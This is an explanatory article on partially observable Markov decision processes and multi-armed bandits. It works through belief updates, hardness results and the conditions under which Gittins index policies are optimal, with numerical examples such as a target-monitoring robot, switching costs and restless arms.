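# When a partially observed decision problem reduces to a multi-armed bandit, and why index policies are then optimal

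## Hidden states, beliefs and bandits

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions about a system whose state the decision-maker cannot see directly. A multi-armed bandit is a much more specialized model in which the decision-maker has several independent processes and works on one at each step, while the others do not change. Finding the best course of action in a POMDP is intractable in general. It is far easier in a bandit, because the decision-maker can compute a score, the Gittins index, for each process separately and then work on the process with the highest score. Some POMDPs are bandits when written in the right form, and others become bandits when the modeller drops a few constraints.

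### The two decision models

The simpler model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the decision-maker sees the state. It has these parts:

- a set of states $x$ and a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(x' \mid x, a)$, the chance that the system moves to state $x'$ after action $a$ in state $x$;
- a reward $r(x, a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $x$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay.

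"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal is to find one that maximizes the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 at step 20 adds about 0.36 to this sum.

A POMDP has all of this, but the decision-maker never sees the new state $x'$ that follows an action $a$. Instead, the decision-maker receives an observation $z$ with probability $O(z \mid x', a)$. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, give the example of deciding when to feed a baby, where hunger is the hidden state and the parent has to guess it from fussiness and the time since the last feed. Researchers have worked on such problems since the 1960s, at first mainly in operations research.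 Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought those techniques to artificial intelligence.

### The belief and how to update it

In an MDP the current state is all that a good policy needs. In a POMDP one noisy observation does not settle what the state is, so earlier observations still matter, and the record of them gets longer at every step. The standard remedy is to replace the record by a belief: the probability distribution over the hidden state, given all actions and observations so far. Write $b(x)$ for the probability of state $x$. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

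$$b'(x') = \frac{O(z \mid x', a)\,\sum_x P(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x)}{\Pr(z \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of being in $x'$ before the observation arrives. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the probability of observing $z$, found by summing the numerator over all $x'$. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

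One example is a monitoring problem from *Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (Lauri and Ritala, 2016). A robot checks locations that may each hold a target, using a sensor that is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not a target is present. Suppose that while the robot watches a location, a target there stays with probability 0.9, and a target appears at an empty location with probability 0.1. The initial belief that a target is present is 0.3.

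1. Predict. The chance that the target is present after one step is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.34$.
2. Weigh the reading. If the sensor reads "present", the two products are $0.95 \times 0.34 = 0.323$ for present and $0.05 \times 0.66 = 0.033$ for absent.
3. Normalise. The reading had probability $0.323 + 0.033 = 0.356$, and the new belief is $0.323 / 0.356 \approx 0.907$.

If the sensor had read "absent", the same steps would have given a belief of $0.017 / 0.644 \approx 0.026$. If the robot stays after the "present" reading and its next reading is "absent", the belief drops from 0.907 to about 0.20. It does not return to 0.3 because the target may have moved between the two readings, which makes the later one better evidence of where the target is now.

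### A POMDP is an MDP over beliefs

The decision-maker can choose optimally using only the belief, without the history. The expected reward of an action is $r(b, a) = \sum_x b(x)\, r(x, a)$, which depends on the history only through $b$. The probability of each possible next observation also depends on the history only through $b$, and the update formula gives the next belief from $b$, $a$ and $z$. The belief therefore acts as the state of an MDP, and the decision-maker always knows it. Krishnamurthy (2015) explains this in full in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, using costs to minimise instead of rewards.

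Let $V(b)$ be the largest expected discounted reward obtainable from belief $b$, and let $\tau(b, a, z)$ stand for the updated belief. Then $V$ satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big\{ r(b, a) + \gamma \sum_z \Pr(z \mid b, a)\, V\big(\tau(b, a, z)\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second is the expected future reward, averaged over the possible observations. An optimal policy takes an action that attains the maximum.

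Adding a decision to the target example shows the effect of the second term. Sending out a crew earns 10 if the target is there and loses 10 if it is not. Giving up and looking both earn 0. The belief is 0.3, two decisions remain, and $\gamma = 0.95$. Sending the crew at once is worth $3 - 7 = -4$, but the robot can look first. With probability 0.356 the belief rises to 0.907, where sending the crew is worth about 8.15; otherwise the belief falls to 0.026, where giving up is best. Looking is therefore worth $0.95 \times 0.356 \times 8.15 \approx 2.76$. Under a one-step greedy policy, which always takes the action with the largest expected immediate reward, looking and giving up would tie.

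With a limited number of decisions left, one can solve the equation backwards by working out the value with one decision left, using that to get the value with two, and so on. Without a limit, the same procedure (value iteration) still converges, because rewards beyond step $N$ can add at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest single reward. For $\gamma = 0.95$, ninety rounds bring the error below 1% of the largest possible total reward, but each round takes a lot of computation.

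### Why planning with beliefs is hard

Even in the two-state example the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so no finite table can list a value for every belief. With $X$ states the belief has $X - 1$ free coordinates, and the number of points in an accurate grid grows exponentially with $X$ (the "curse of dimensionality").

Over a finite horizon, the grid is unnecessary because the value function is piecewise linear in the belief, as the operations researcher Edward Sondik showed in the 1970s, so a finite list of vectors describes it exactly. But the list can grow very fast. With $A$ actions and $Z$ possible observations, one round turns a list of $n$ vectors into as many as $A n^Z$. With two actions and two observations, a single vector can become 2, then 8, 128 and 32,768, and more than two billion after the fifth round. Usually many of these vectors are useless and an algorithm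 can prune them, but Krishnamurthy notes that in the worst case it can prune none.

Another approach is to search only the beliefs reachable from the current one. Each action followed by each observation leads to a new belief, so the tree of beliefs branches at every step (the "curse of history"). Lauri and Ritala ran such an exhaustive search for a robot on a grid of 36 locations. The robot could stay or move to a neighbouring cell, and it got one of two readings, so there were at most ten branches per step. The search visited about 400 beliefs on average when planning three decisions ahead, 3,800 for four, 36,000 for five and 350,000 for six.

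Those 36 locations also make the joint state space very large. A system of $L$ hidden components with $X$ states each has $X^L$ joint states. For 36 targets, each present or absent, that is $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion. When the components are independent, the decision-maker can keep a separate belief for each, which takes 36 numbers instead of 69 billion. But the value function still depends on all 36 numbers together, because a step used on one target can't be used on the others.

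Better algorithms are unlikely to remove these obstacles in general. Ordinary MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if every problem in PSPACE has one, which few people believe. The same paper also shows that most likely no efficient controller can carry out an optimal policy online, even after an arbitrary amount of computation in advance.

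Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not help in the worst case either. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a history-dependent policy within a fixed fraction of the optimum for every POMDP, unless P = PSPACE. These results are for a finite horizon. For an infinite one, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy achieves more than a given value, and their proof covers discounted rewards. Value iteration can still get as close to the optimal value as one likes, but it cannot always determine which side of a threshold that value lies on. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs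 and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) surveys the cases and keeps the basic classification.

These are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues note that fast algorithms do well on many particular POMDPs. Much research therefore looks for structure that makes planning easier. Dobson and colleagues, for example, assume that a decoder can correctly guess the hidden state from a single observation with at least some fixed probability, whatever the state is. Their algorithm then finds a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which is somewhat slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. This assumption restricts the observations but not the dynamics. Bandit structure does nearly the opposite, strictly limiting what an action can affect while allowing arbitrarily poor observations.

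### Bandits and index policies

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of them and pulls one arm at a time. That arm pays a reward and changes state, while the others pay nothing and keep their states. The arms must also be independent, so they are linked only by the rule that the gambler cannot pull two at once. In applications, an arm may be a research project, a job waiting for a machine, or a target that a sensor can look at.

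Much of the machine-learning literature uses "bandit" for a different problem, in which the player does not know the reward distributions and tries to keep regret low, where regret is the shortfall in reward relative to always playing the best arm. In the Bayesian, discounted setting, the player has a full probabilistic model of every arm and maximises expected discounted reward, so learning consists only of conditioning on past observations. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) draws this distinction for a closely related problem.

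If the player cannot see an arm's state, a bandit model can use the player's belief about that state instead. Playing the arm yields an observation that updates this belief, while the beliefs about the idle arms stay the same.

An index policy computes a number for each arm from that arm's current state (or belief) and plays the arm with the highest number. Not every index is a good one. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with boxes that cost 1 each to open, where the player can open as many as they like but keeps only one prize. The player already has a prize of 10 and faces two closed boxes. The first holds 14 with probability 1/2, the second holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the player ranks the boxes by the expected gain from opening one and then stopping, the first box ranks higher, and the resulting policy earns 11.3 on average. The Gittins index ranks the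 second box higher, and that policy earns 11.4, which is optimal. The gap is small here but can be arbitrarily large in other instances.

In a discounted multi-armed bandit, it is optimal to always play the arm with the largest Gittins index. Krishnamurthy calls this highest-index rule "greedy", but it can differ from the one-step greedy policy because the Gittins index also accounts for an arm's possible future rewards.

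The reduction to a bandit can save a great deal of computation. Suppose that 36 targets really are the arms of a bandit, and that a grid of 100 points is fine enough for the belief about each. A planner who treats the system as one POMDP has $100^{36} = 10^{72}$ combinations of beliefs to consider. Finding the indices requires solving only 36 separate problems with 100 points each, or just one if the targets are all alike. But an arm with a hidden state is still a small POMDP, and Krishnamurthy warns that computing its index becomes intractable when the arm has many states. The reduction therefore helps most when a large system breaks up into many small arms.

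## The four requirements of a bandit and what each rules out

A large system splits into the arms of a bandit only under certain conditions. Mahajan and Teneketzis (2008), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, list four features that set bandits apart from other problems of sequential control:

1. The player plays one arm at a time and decides only which arm to play, with no say in how that arm evolves.
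2. Idle arms stay frozen, meaning that their states do not change.
3. The arms are independent of each other.
4. Idle arms pay nothing.

If a problem meets all four requirements, and the player discounts rewards by the same factor γ at every step of an infinite horizon, the highest-index rule is optimal. The fourth requirement is mostly a convenience, but if one of the first three fails, the rule can lose a large part of the attainable reward, even with only two or three arms.

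### The model in equations

Each arm has its own clock, which advances only when the player plays that arm. Write $a_t$ for the arm played at step $t$, $n_i(t)$ for the number of times the player has played arm $i$ before step $t$, and $x_i(n)$ for the state of arm $i$ after $n$ plays. Then

$$n_i(t+1) = \begin{cases} n_i(t) + 1 & \text{if } a_t = i, \\ n_i(t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_i(n+1) = f_i\big(x_i(n), w_i(n)\big).$$

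The function $f_i$ is fixed and known. The $w_i(n)$ are random draws, independent from play to play and from arm to arm, and the starting states are independent of them. The player wants to maximise

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i\big(x_i(n_i(t))\big) \quad \text{with } i = a_t.$$

All four requirements are visible here. The player's decision does not appear in $f_i$, so the player can't control how an arm's state changes. An arm's state changes only when its own clock advances. $f_i$ does not depend on other arms' states or random draws. Each step adds one reward, from the arm in play.

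Suppose the player plays arms 1, 1, 2 and 1 in that order. The clocks then read 3 and 1, and the arms are in states $x_1(3)$ and $x_2(1)$. With the same random draws, playing arm 1 three times and arm 2 once in any other order would lead to the same two states and change only the timing of the rewards.

Mahajan and Teneketzis loosen the equations a little by letting an arm's next state depend on its entire past instead of only its present state. The highest-index rule is still optimal, but the index is much easier to compute for a Markov arm.

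### Why no choice is irrevocable

Behind the requirements lies a common reason: a player who passes over an arm can come back to it later and find the same sequence of rewards, only discounted. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, illustrates this with two lists of rewards, one for each arm:

- arm 1: 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 1
- arm 2: 5, 6, 2, 15, 2, 7

A player normally doesn't know these numbers in advance, but suppose they are known and each arm gives no reward after its sixth play. A policy is a way of merging the two lists into one without changing the order within either. A one-step greedy policy always takes the larger of the two next rewards, which gives 5, 6, 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 2, 15, 2, 7, 1. At γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward is 45.38. Taking the first five rewards of arm 1, then all of arm 2, then arm 1's last reward gives 46.76. This second policy delays arm 2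 by five steps, which multiplies the value of all its rewards by $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, but it still collects all of them.

The Gittins index finds the better order. For an arm in state $x$ it is

$$G_i(x) = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^n r_i(x_i(n)) \,\Big|\, x_i(0) = x\Big]}{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^n \,\Big|\, x_i(0) = x\Big]},$$

where $\tau$ is a stopping time, a rule for when to stop that uses only what the player has seen so far. The numerator is the discounted reward up to that moment and the denominator is the discounted time spent. For arm 1, stopping after one play gives a ratio of 3, stopping after two gives $12/1.9 \approx 6.32$, and the best choice, stopping after the 12, gives about 7.25. The best ratio for arm 2 is about 6.67, reached after the 15. So the highest-index rule begins with arm 1, even though its first reward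 is smaller.

Mahajan and Teneketzis call this way of planning forward induction. The planner finds the plan and stopping time with the highest reward per unit of discounted time, follows that plan until the stopping time, and then repeats the search. This works poorly in most decision problems because the options passed over at the start may be gone by the time the first plan stops. In a bandit, those options all remain available, so following the plan with the highest reward rate first doesn't take away any later options.

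Gittins used a car journey to show how forward induction fails outside bandit problems. A driver wants to arrive as early as possible and can choose among several roads of equal length that cross at various points. Forward induction picks the route with the highest average speed over some first stretch. Suppose one route has 5 miles of motorway at 70 miles per hour followed by 15 miles at 15, while another allows a steady 50 for all 20 miles. Forward induction chooses the motorway, and the journey takes 64 minutes instead of 24. The driver cannot take the fast 5 miles and then the good part of the other road, because taking one exit at a crossroads rules out the others. A robot that can only step to a neighbouring location has the same difficulty, and Lauri and Ritala note that an index policy is therefore not optimal in general for their monitoring problem.

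The constant discount factor matters for the same reason. With it, a wait of five steps shrinks every reward in an arm's sequence by the same proportion, so their relative sizes don't change. With other ways of discounting, or with a deadline, a wait can change how the arm's early rewards compare with its later ones.

New arms may, however, appear during play. Whittle showed that the highest-index rule remains optimal in these arm-acquiring bandits. Mahajan and Teneketzis explain that when arrivals are independent and identically distributed across steps, the rule remains optimal because future arrivals do not depend on past choices, so an arm the player leaves waiting keeps its rewards.

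### Arms that the player can steer

Suppose arm A can run in two ways, and the player must choose between them at the first play. The quick way gives a reward of 6 on the first play. The slow way gives 0 on the first play and 10 on the second. Neither gives any reward after that. If A is the only arm and γ = 0.9, the slow way is better, since it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the quick way is worth 6.

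Suppose the player can also choose arm B, which yields a reward of 5 on every play. Playing B from the start gives a total discounted reward of $5/(1 - 0.9) = 50$. Playing A the quick way and then switching to B gives $6 + 0.9 \times 50 = 51$. Playing A the slow way first gives $9 + 0.81 \times 50 = 49.5$, which is less than playing B from the start. The slow way yields 3 more from A than the quick way, but it delays B by an extra step, which reduces the discounted reward from B by 4.5.

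The better way to run A depends on what else the player could do, so it can't be determined from A alone, even by comparing the indices of the two ways. The quick way has index 6 and the slow way $9/1.9 \approx 4.74$, and the quick way is indeed better when B gives a reward of 5 per play. But if B gives only 2 per play, the quick way leads to a total of $6 + 0.9 \times 20 = 24$ and the slow way to $9 + 0.81 \times 20 = 25.2$. The better way switches when B's reward per play passes $10/3$.

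Arms with internal choices are called superprocesses, a model that Gittins credited to Nash, according to the review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026). An index rule is still optimal for them if each arm has one internal policy that is best whatever the alternative is worth. Mahajan and Teneketzis represent the alternative as a retirement reward, which the player receives for giving up the arm, so the same policy must be best for every size of reward. Arm A fails this condition because its best internal policy changes with the size of the reward.

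*Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) calls this condition Whittle's condition and describes it as the only known exception to the general failure of indices for superprocesses. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) calls it buyout-independent control. Mahajan and Teneketzis consider it quite restrictive and hard to satisfy in most problems. For example, *Local hedging* notes that when a player searching among closed boxes may also take a box without opening it, a box meets the condition only if looking inside is never worthwhile.

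### Idle arms that change

Arm A gives a reward of 5 on its first play and nothing afterwards. Arm B gives a reward of 4 on its first play and nothing afterwards, but it becomes worthless if the player leaves it idle for one step. The indices, computed from each arm's own plays, are 5 and 4. The highest-index rule therefore plays A first and loses B's reward, for a total of 5. Playing B first and then A gives $4 + 0.9 \times 5 = 8.5$.

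If B did not perish, starting with A would be right, giving $5 + 0.9 \times 4 = 8.6$ against 8.5 for starting with B. The rule puts A first because a delay normally only discounts B's reward, but here the delay loses B entirely.

The index rule can also fail when an arm improves while idle. Suppose B gives a reward of 6 if played at once but 10 if it has rested for a step, and again gives a reward only once. Its index at the start is 6, so the rule plays B before A, for a total of $6 + 0.9 \times 5 = 10.5$. Playing A first while B rests gives $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$.

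An arm can also cause this problem by becoming unavailable, even if its state does not change. Dayanik and colleagues, in *Index policies for discounted bandit problems with availability constraints*, give the example of a foreman who cannot schedule certain jobs because a delivery of raw materials is late. The foreman cannot count on returning to those jobs at will, and the Gittins index policy is not optimal in general.

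Still, an index policy may be optimal in particular cases, and Righter and Shanthikumar (1998) give conditions under which one is optimal for arms that expire independently. Problems whose arms change while idle are called restless bandits, and their index policies usually need a different index. Many scheduling problems meet the requirement that idle arms stay frozen, since an unfinished job often doesn't change while it is set aside. Jacko (2011) finds the same assumption in job sequencing and in models of searching for a hidden object.

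### Arms that carry news about each other

The independence requirement rules out a problem in which three arms depend on one hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 on every play and arm 2 gives 0. If the bit is 1, these rewards are swapped. The player does not observe the rewards during play. Arm 3 always gives 0, but playing it reveals the bit.

A player who never uses arm 3 learns nothing and expects 0.5 per play from either of the other arms, for a discounted total of $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$. A player who starts with arm 3 earns 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. But the index of arm 3 is 0, since every stopping time gives a total reward of 0 from that arm, while arms 1 and 2 each have index 0.5. The highest-index rule therefore never plays arm 3 and earns 5 instead of 9.

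An index computed from one arm's rewards leaves out any benefit that playing that arm brings to another arm. Playing arm 3 also changes the player's probability that arm 1 pays from 1/2 to either 0 or 1. When an arm's state is the player's belief about it, this violates the requirement that idle arms stay frozen.

The example works only if the player doesn't see the payments. If the player saw them, one play of arm 1 would reveal the bit and earn 0.5 on average, for a total of $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$, so arm 3 would be useless. The highest-index rule would also earn 9.5, even if it treated arms 1 and 2 as unrelated, because it would leave arm 1 after a payment of 0 and stay with it after a payment of 1. So when arms are dependent, the highest-index rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it still can be.

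A hundred identical arms satisfy the independence requirement as long as the behaviour of one gives no information about the others. A common case where the requirement fails is Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the maximum of an unknown function by evaluating it at chosen points. Scully and Terenin point out that models of such functions usually treat the values as correlated, so one evaluation changes the estimates at other points.

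### Payments for idle arms

The fourth requirement is different because a problem that breaks it can still be equivalent to a bandit. Mahajan and Teneketzis give the example of the tax problem, in which one machine runs at a time and the others are frozen, but each idle machine incurs a tax that depends on its state. The aim is to minimize the total discounted tax.

The taxes affect which machine should run. Suppose two jobs each need one play to finish. Job A is taxed 1 for every step it waits, and job B is taxed 2. Finishing B first gives a total tax of 1, while finishing A first gives 2. Deleting the taxes would make the two orders look equally good.

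The tax on a frozen machine stays the same until someone plays it. We can therefore charge or credit each play for the change it causes in future taxes, which turns the problem into an ordinary bandit with the same optimal policies. This conversion relies on the other three requirements. If idle machines changed state by themselves, their taxes would change without a play to charge or credit for the difference.

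### Switching costs

In many applications, switching arms takes time or money, for example because a machine needs a new set-up. The highest-index rule is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

Mahajan and Teneketzis take an example from Asawa and Teneketzis in which arm 1 pays 20, then 18, then nothing, and arm 2 pays 19, then 17, then nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, and the player pays 3 on every change of arm, including the first play. Each arm's rewards decline, so its Gittins index is its next reward, and the highest-index rule alternates between the arms. A more patient player finishes arm 1 before starting arm 2.

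| Order of play | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total with switching costs | Total if switching were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 17 | 16 × 0.5 | 15 × 0.25 | 14 × 0.125 | 30.5 | 36.125 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 17 | 18 × 0.5 | 16 × 0.25 | 17 × 0.125 | 32.125 | 35.875 |

The four step columns include the switching costs. Alternating does better than the other policy when switching is free, but worse when switching costs 3.

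The switching cost means that a player who leaves an arm must pay to return to it. Arm 1's next reward is worth 18 while the player is on that arm, but only 15 after a switch to arm 2, because returning costs 3. Each arm's state could include whether the arm is currently set up, but that part of the state changes when the player leaves, so the arms no longer stay frozen while unplayed. A bandit with switching costs can thus be rewritten as a restless bandit.

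Banks and Sundaram (1994) proved in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* that no index is optimal in every bandit with switching costs, even if every switch costs the same known amount. This includes indices that take the switching cost into account and give a bonus to the arm in use. The value of staying on an arm depends on whether the player might want to return to it after leaving, which depends on the other arms. An index cannot use that information, because an arm's index must not depend on the other arms.

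Their proof ends with a numerical contradiction. The example uses arms that pay their success probability on the first play and then pay either 1 forever (a success) or 0 forever. Let γ = 0.5 and let each switch cost 0.5. Comparisons with arms that pay a known constant amount determine any optimal index, up to a rescaling. The index is 0.300 for an arm in use with success probability 3/17 and about 0.302 for an idle arm with success probability 27/50. The index rule therefore switches to the idle arm, for an expected total of 0.580. Playing the arm in use once more, and switching only if it fails, gives about 0.592.

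The idle arm's index is too high for this pair because it includes the value of going back to the previous arm if the idle arm fails. Going back is profitable when the previous arm yields a constant 0.302, but not when its success probability is 3/17, because the 0.5 needed to return exceeds what that arm is worth.

Indices still give some guidance when switching arms incurs a cost. Asawa and Teneketzis give each arm two indices. The ordinary Gittins index applies when the arm is already in use, and the switching index, which subtracts the switching cost from the numerator of the same ratio, applies when it is not. In the example with rewards 20 and 18, the switching ratio for arm 1 is $(20 - 3)/1 = 17$ for one play and $(20 + 9 - 3)/1.5 \approx 17.3$ for two, so two plays are better, which agrees with the patient order. The player can use these indices to decide how long to stay on an arm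 after switching to it. But as *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits with Switching Costs* also notes, they describe optimal policies only partially. Choosing which arm to switch to still requires backward induction in general.

A cost that the player pays only on first using an arm does not prevent an index policy from being optimal. Banks and Sundaram contrast their result with the box-opening problem, where an index rule is optimal even though each box has an opening cost. The player pays that cost once and can return to the box for free, so the cost can be counted as part of the arm's own sequence of rewards.

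### Several plays per step

The first requirement also limits the player to one arm at a time. With two machines or two sensors, playing the two arms with the highest indices is not optimal in general.

Suppose two different jobs can be played at each step. Jobs A and B each yield a reward of 6 on a single play, and job C yields 5 on each of two plays, which must happen in different steps. Finished jobs yield nothing. At γ = 0.9, the indices of A, B and C are 6, 6 and 5. The index policy therefore plays A and B together and then C twice, for a total discounted reward of $12 + 0.9 \times 5 + 0.81 \times 5 = 20.55$. Playing A and C first and then B and C yields $11 + 0.9 \times 11 = 20.9$, so the index policy is not optimal here.

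The loss occurs because one of the two machines has nothing to do once only C is left, even though C still has all its rewards after waiting. That unused capacity cannot be recovered. The best choice for one machine therefore depends on what the other will have available later, so the player has to choose the arms jointly.

Pandelis and Teneketzis (1999), in *On the optimality of the Gittins index rule for multi-armed bandits*, found a condition under which playing the arms with the highest indices is still optimal. It requires the indices of different arms to be far apart. Whenever one arm's index $G_i$ exceeds another's index $G_j$ at any of the successive stages of their play, it must also satisfy

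$$(1 - \gamma)\, G_i > G_j.$$

Dividing by $1 - \gamma$ shows that $G_i$ has to exceed $G_j/(1-\gamma)$, which is what a player would get by collecting $G_j$ at every step forever. One step at the higher rate is then worth more than anything the lower arm could add by starting earlier. $G_i$ must be more than ten times $G_j$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and more than a hundred times $G_j$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the condition will rarely hold when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

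In the example, the condition requires A and B to yield more than 50 each, but the index rule beats the alternative once they yield more than 9.5. If they yield 10, the index rule earns 28.55 and the alternative earns 28.5. Pandelis and Teneketzis likewise show by examples that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that relaxing it can make the index rule fail.

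## Testing a problem with hidden states against the requirements

When states are hidden, the decision-maker acts on beliefs, so the bandit's arms must also be beliefs. A POMDP is a bandit if its joint belief splits into separate beliefs and each action changes only one of them. It is not obvious whether the joint belief will split from the transition probabilities, observation probabilities, rewards and initial belief that a modeller starts with. Lauri and Ritala give conditions on the model that guarantee it will.

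### Five conditions on the model

Suppose the hidden state consists of several variables, such as the presence or absence of a target at each of 36 locations. Divide these variables into blocks and write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$, where $x_i$ holds the values of all the variables in block $i$. The conditions are:

1. Each action concerns one non-empty block, and no two actions share a variable. We can then give each action $a$ the same number as its block $x_a$.
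2. Only the played block moves, and its movement depends only on its own state. It goes from $x_a$ to $x'_a$ with probability $P_a(x'_a \mid x_a)$, while $x'_i = x_i$ for every other block.
3. The observation depends only on the played block: $O(z \mid x', a) = O_a(z \mid x'_a)$.
4. The initial belief treats the blocks as independent: $b_0(x) = \prod_i b_{0,i}(x_i)$.
5. The reward depends only on the played block, either through its state, as $r_a(x_a)$, or through the player's belief about it.

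The first three requirements are Lauri and Ritala's Properties 1 to 3, and the fourth is a separate assumption in their result. They do not list the fifth because they use one particular reward and prove that it meets this requirement.

Variables in the same block may influence each other. If wear in a pump causes leaks, for example, wear and leakage can form one block. Two variables must be in the same block if one affects how the other changes, if a single observation or reward depends on both, or if the initial belief makes them dependent. Once the blocks are found, the last check is that each action concerns only one block and that no two actions concern the same block.

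The second part of that check often fails. In the earlier example, where a robot could look for a target or send out a crew, both actions concerned the same target, so the problem as stated is not a bandit. Mahajan and Teneketzis describe a search in which the sensor has several modes. The player chooses both a location and a mode for examining it, so each location is a superprocess.

An action such as waiting may not concern any hidden variable. Adding a dummy variable with one possible value fixes this, and waiting becomes an arm whose reward is always 0.

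### Why the belief stays a product

Suppose the current belief is a product, $b(x) = \prod_i b_i(x_i)$, and the player takes action $a$ and observes $z$. The belief update has the same three steps as before.

1. Predict. An idle block can only have reached $x'_i$ by already being there, so its factor stays the same. The predicted belief is
$$\hat b_a(x'_a) \prod_{i \ne a} b_i(x'_i), \qquad \text{where } \hat b_a(x'_a) = \sum_{x_a} P_a(x'_a \mid x_a)\, b_a(x_a).$$
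2. Weigh the reading. Multiplying by $O_a(z \mid x'_a)$ changes only the first factor.
3. Normalise. The idle factors each sum to 1, so the probability of the reading is $\sum_{x'_a} O_a(z \mid x'_a)\, \hat b_a(x'_a)$. This depends on $b_a$ alone.

The new belief is therefore

$$b'(x') = \frac{O_a(z \mid x'_a)\, \hat b_a(x'_a)}{\Pr(z \mid b_a, a)} \prod_{i \ne a} b_i(x'_i).$$

The updated belief is again a product, and the factors for the idle blocks are unchanged. Since the initial belief is a product, so is every later one, whichever arms the player chooses. The hidden states of arms 1 and 2 remain independent under this belief even if the player chooses arm 2 because of a reading from arm 1. The player already knows why they made the choice, so it gives them no further information about the hidden states.

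We can check this with two of the locations from the target example. The belief that a target is present is 0.3 at location 1 and 0.6 at location 2. The probabilities of movement and sensor errors are the same as before. The robot watches location 1, its sensor reads "present", and nothing moves at location 2.

| Location 1 | Location 2 | Belief before | After predicting | After weighing | New belief |
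|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.18 | 0.204 | 0.1938 | 0.544 |
| present | absent | 0.12 | 0.136 | 0.1292 | 0.363 |
| absent | present | 0.42 | 0.396 | 0.0198 | 0.056 |
| absent | absent | 0.28 | 0.264 | 0.0132 | 0.037 |

Adding the first two rows of the last column gives 0.907 for location 1, the same as when we treated that location alone. Adding the first and third gives 0.6 for location 2, as before.

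So $b_i$ can serve as the state of arm $i$. When the player plays the arm, $b_i$ moves to one of several new beliefs, one for each possible reading, with probabilities that depend only on $b_i$. This matches the equation for a bandit arm in the previous section, with the reading as the random draw. Each arm's sequence of beliefs is therefore a Markov chain, and Scully and Terenin describe the common feature of Gittins index problems as repeatedly choosing which of several independent Markov chains to advance.

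*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) states the index theorem for arms with countably many states, but beliefs form a continuum. The theorem still applies when there are finitely many possible observations. With $Z$ possible observations, an arm that starts from a known belief can reach at most $Z^n$ different beliefs after $n$ plays, so it can reach only countably many in total.

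The next table matches the conditions to the requirements for a bandit and gives a way in which each can fail.

| Condition on the POMDP | Requirement that it helps to secure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate block for each action | One arm at a time, with no say in how it evolves | The sensor has two modes for the same target |
| Only the played block moves | Idle arms stay frozen | Targets come and go while nobody is watching |
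| Observation depends only on the played block | Idle arms stay frozen; arms are independent | The sensor also picks up echoes from the next location |
| Initial belief is a product | Arms are independent | There is exactly one target, in one of two places |
| Reward depends only on the played block | Idle arms pay nothing | Every undetected target does damage at each step |

These conditions concern only the structure of the arms. The highest-index rule also requires an infinite horizon, a constant discount factor, and every arm to be available at every step.

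### The idle belief must stay frozen

With hidden states, the requirement that idle arms stay frozen applies to the player's belief. The belief can change even if the player receives no data. Suppose that targets keep moving while the robot is elsewhere, again with probability 0.9 of staying and 0.1 of appearing. If the robot leaves a location with a belief of 0.907, the belief one step later is

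$$0.9 \times 0.907 + 0.1 \times 0.093 \approx 0.826.$$

The belief falls to 0.761 after two steps and 0.544 after ten, as the old reading becomes less informative. A belief below 0.5 rises in the same way, so a location that looked empty becomes more promising while the robot isn't checking it. Waiting therefore changes the rewards available from the arm, so the problem is a restless bandit.

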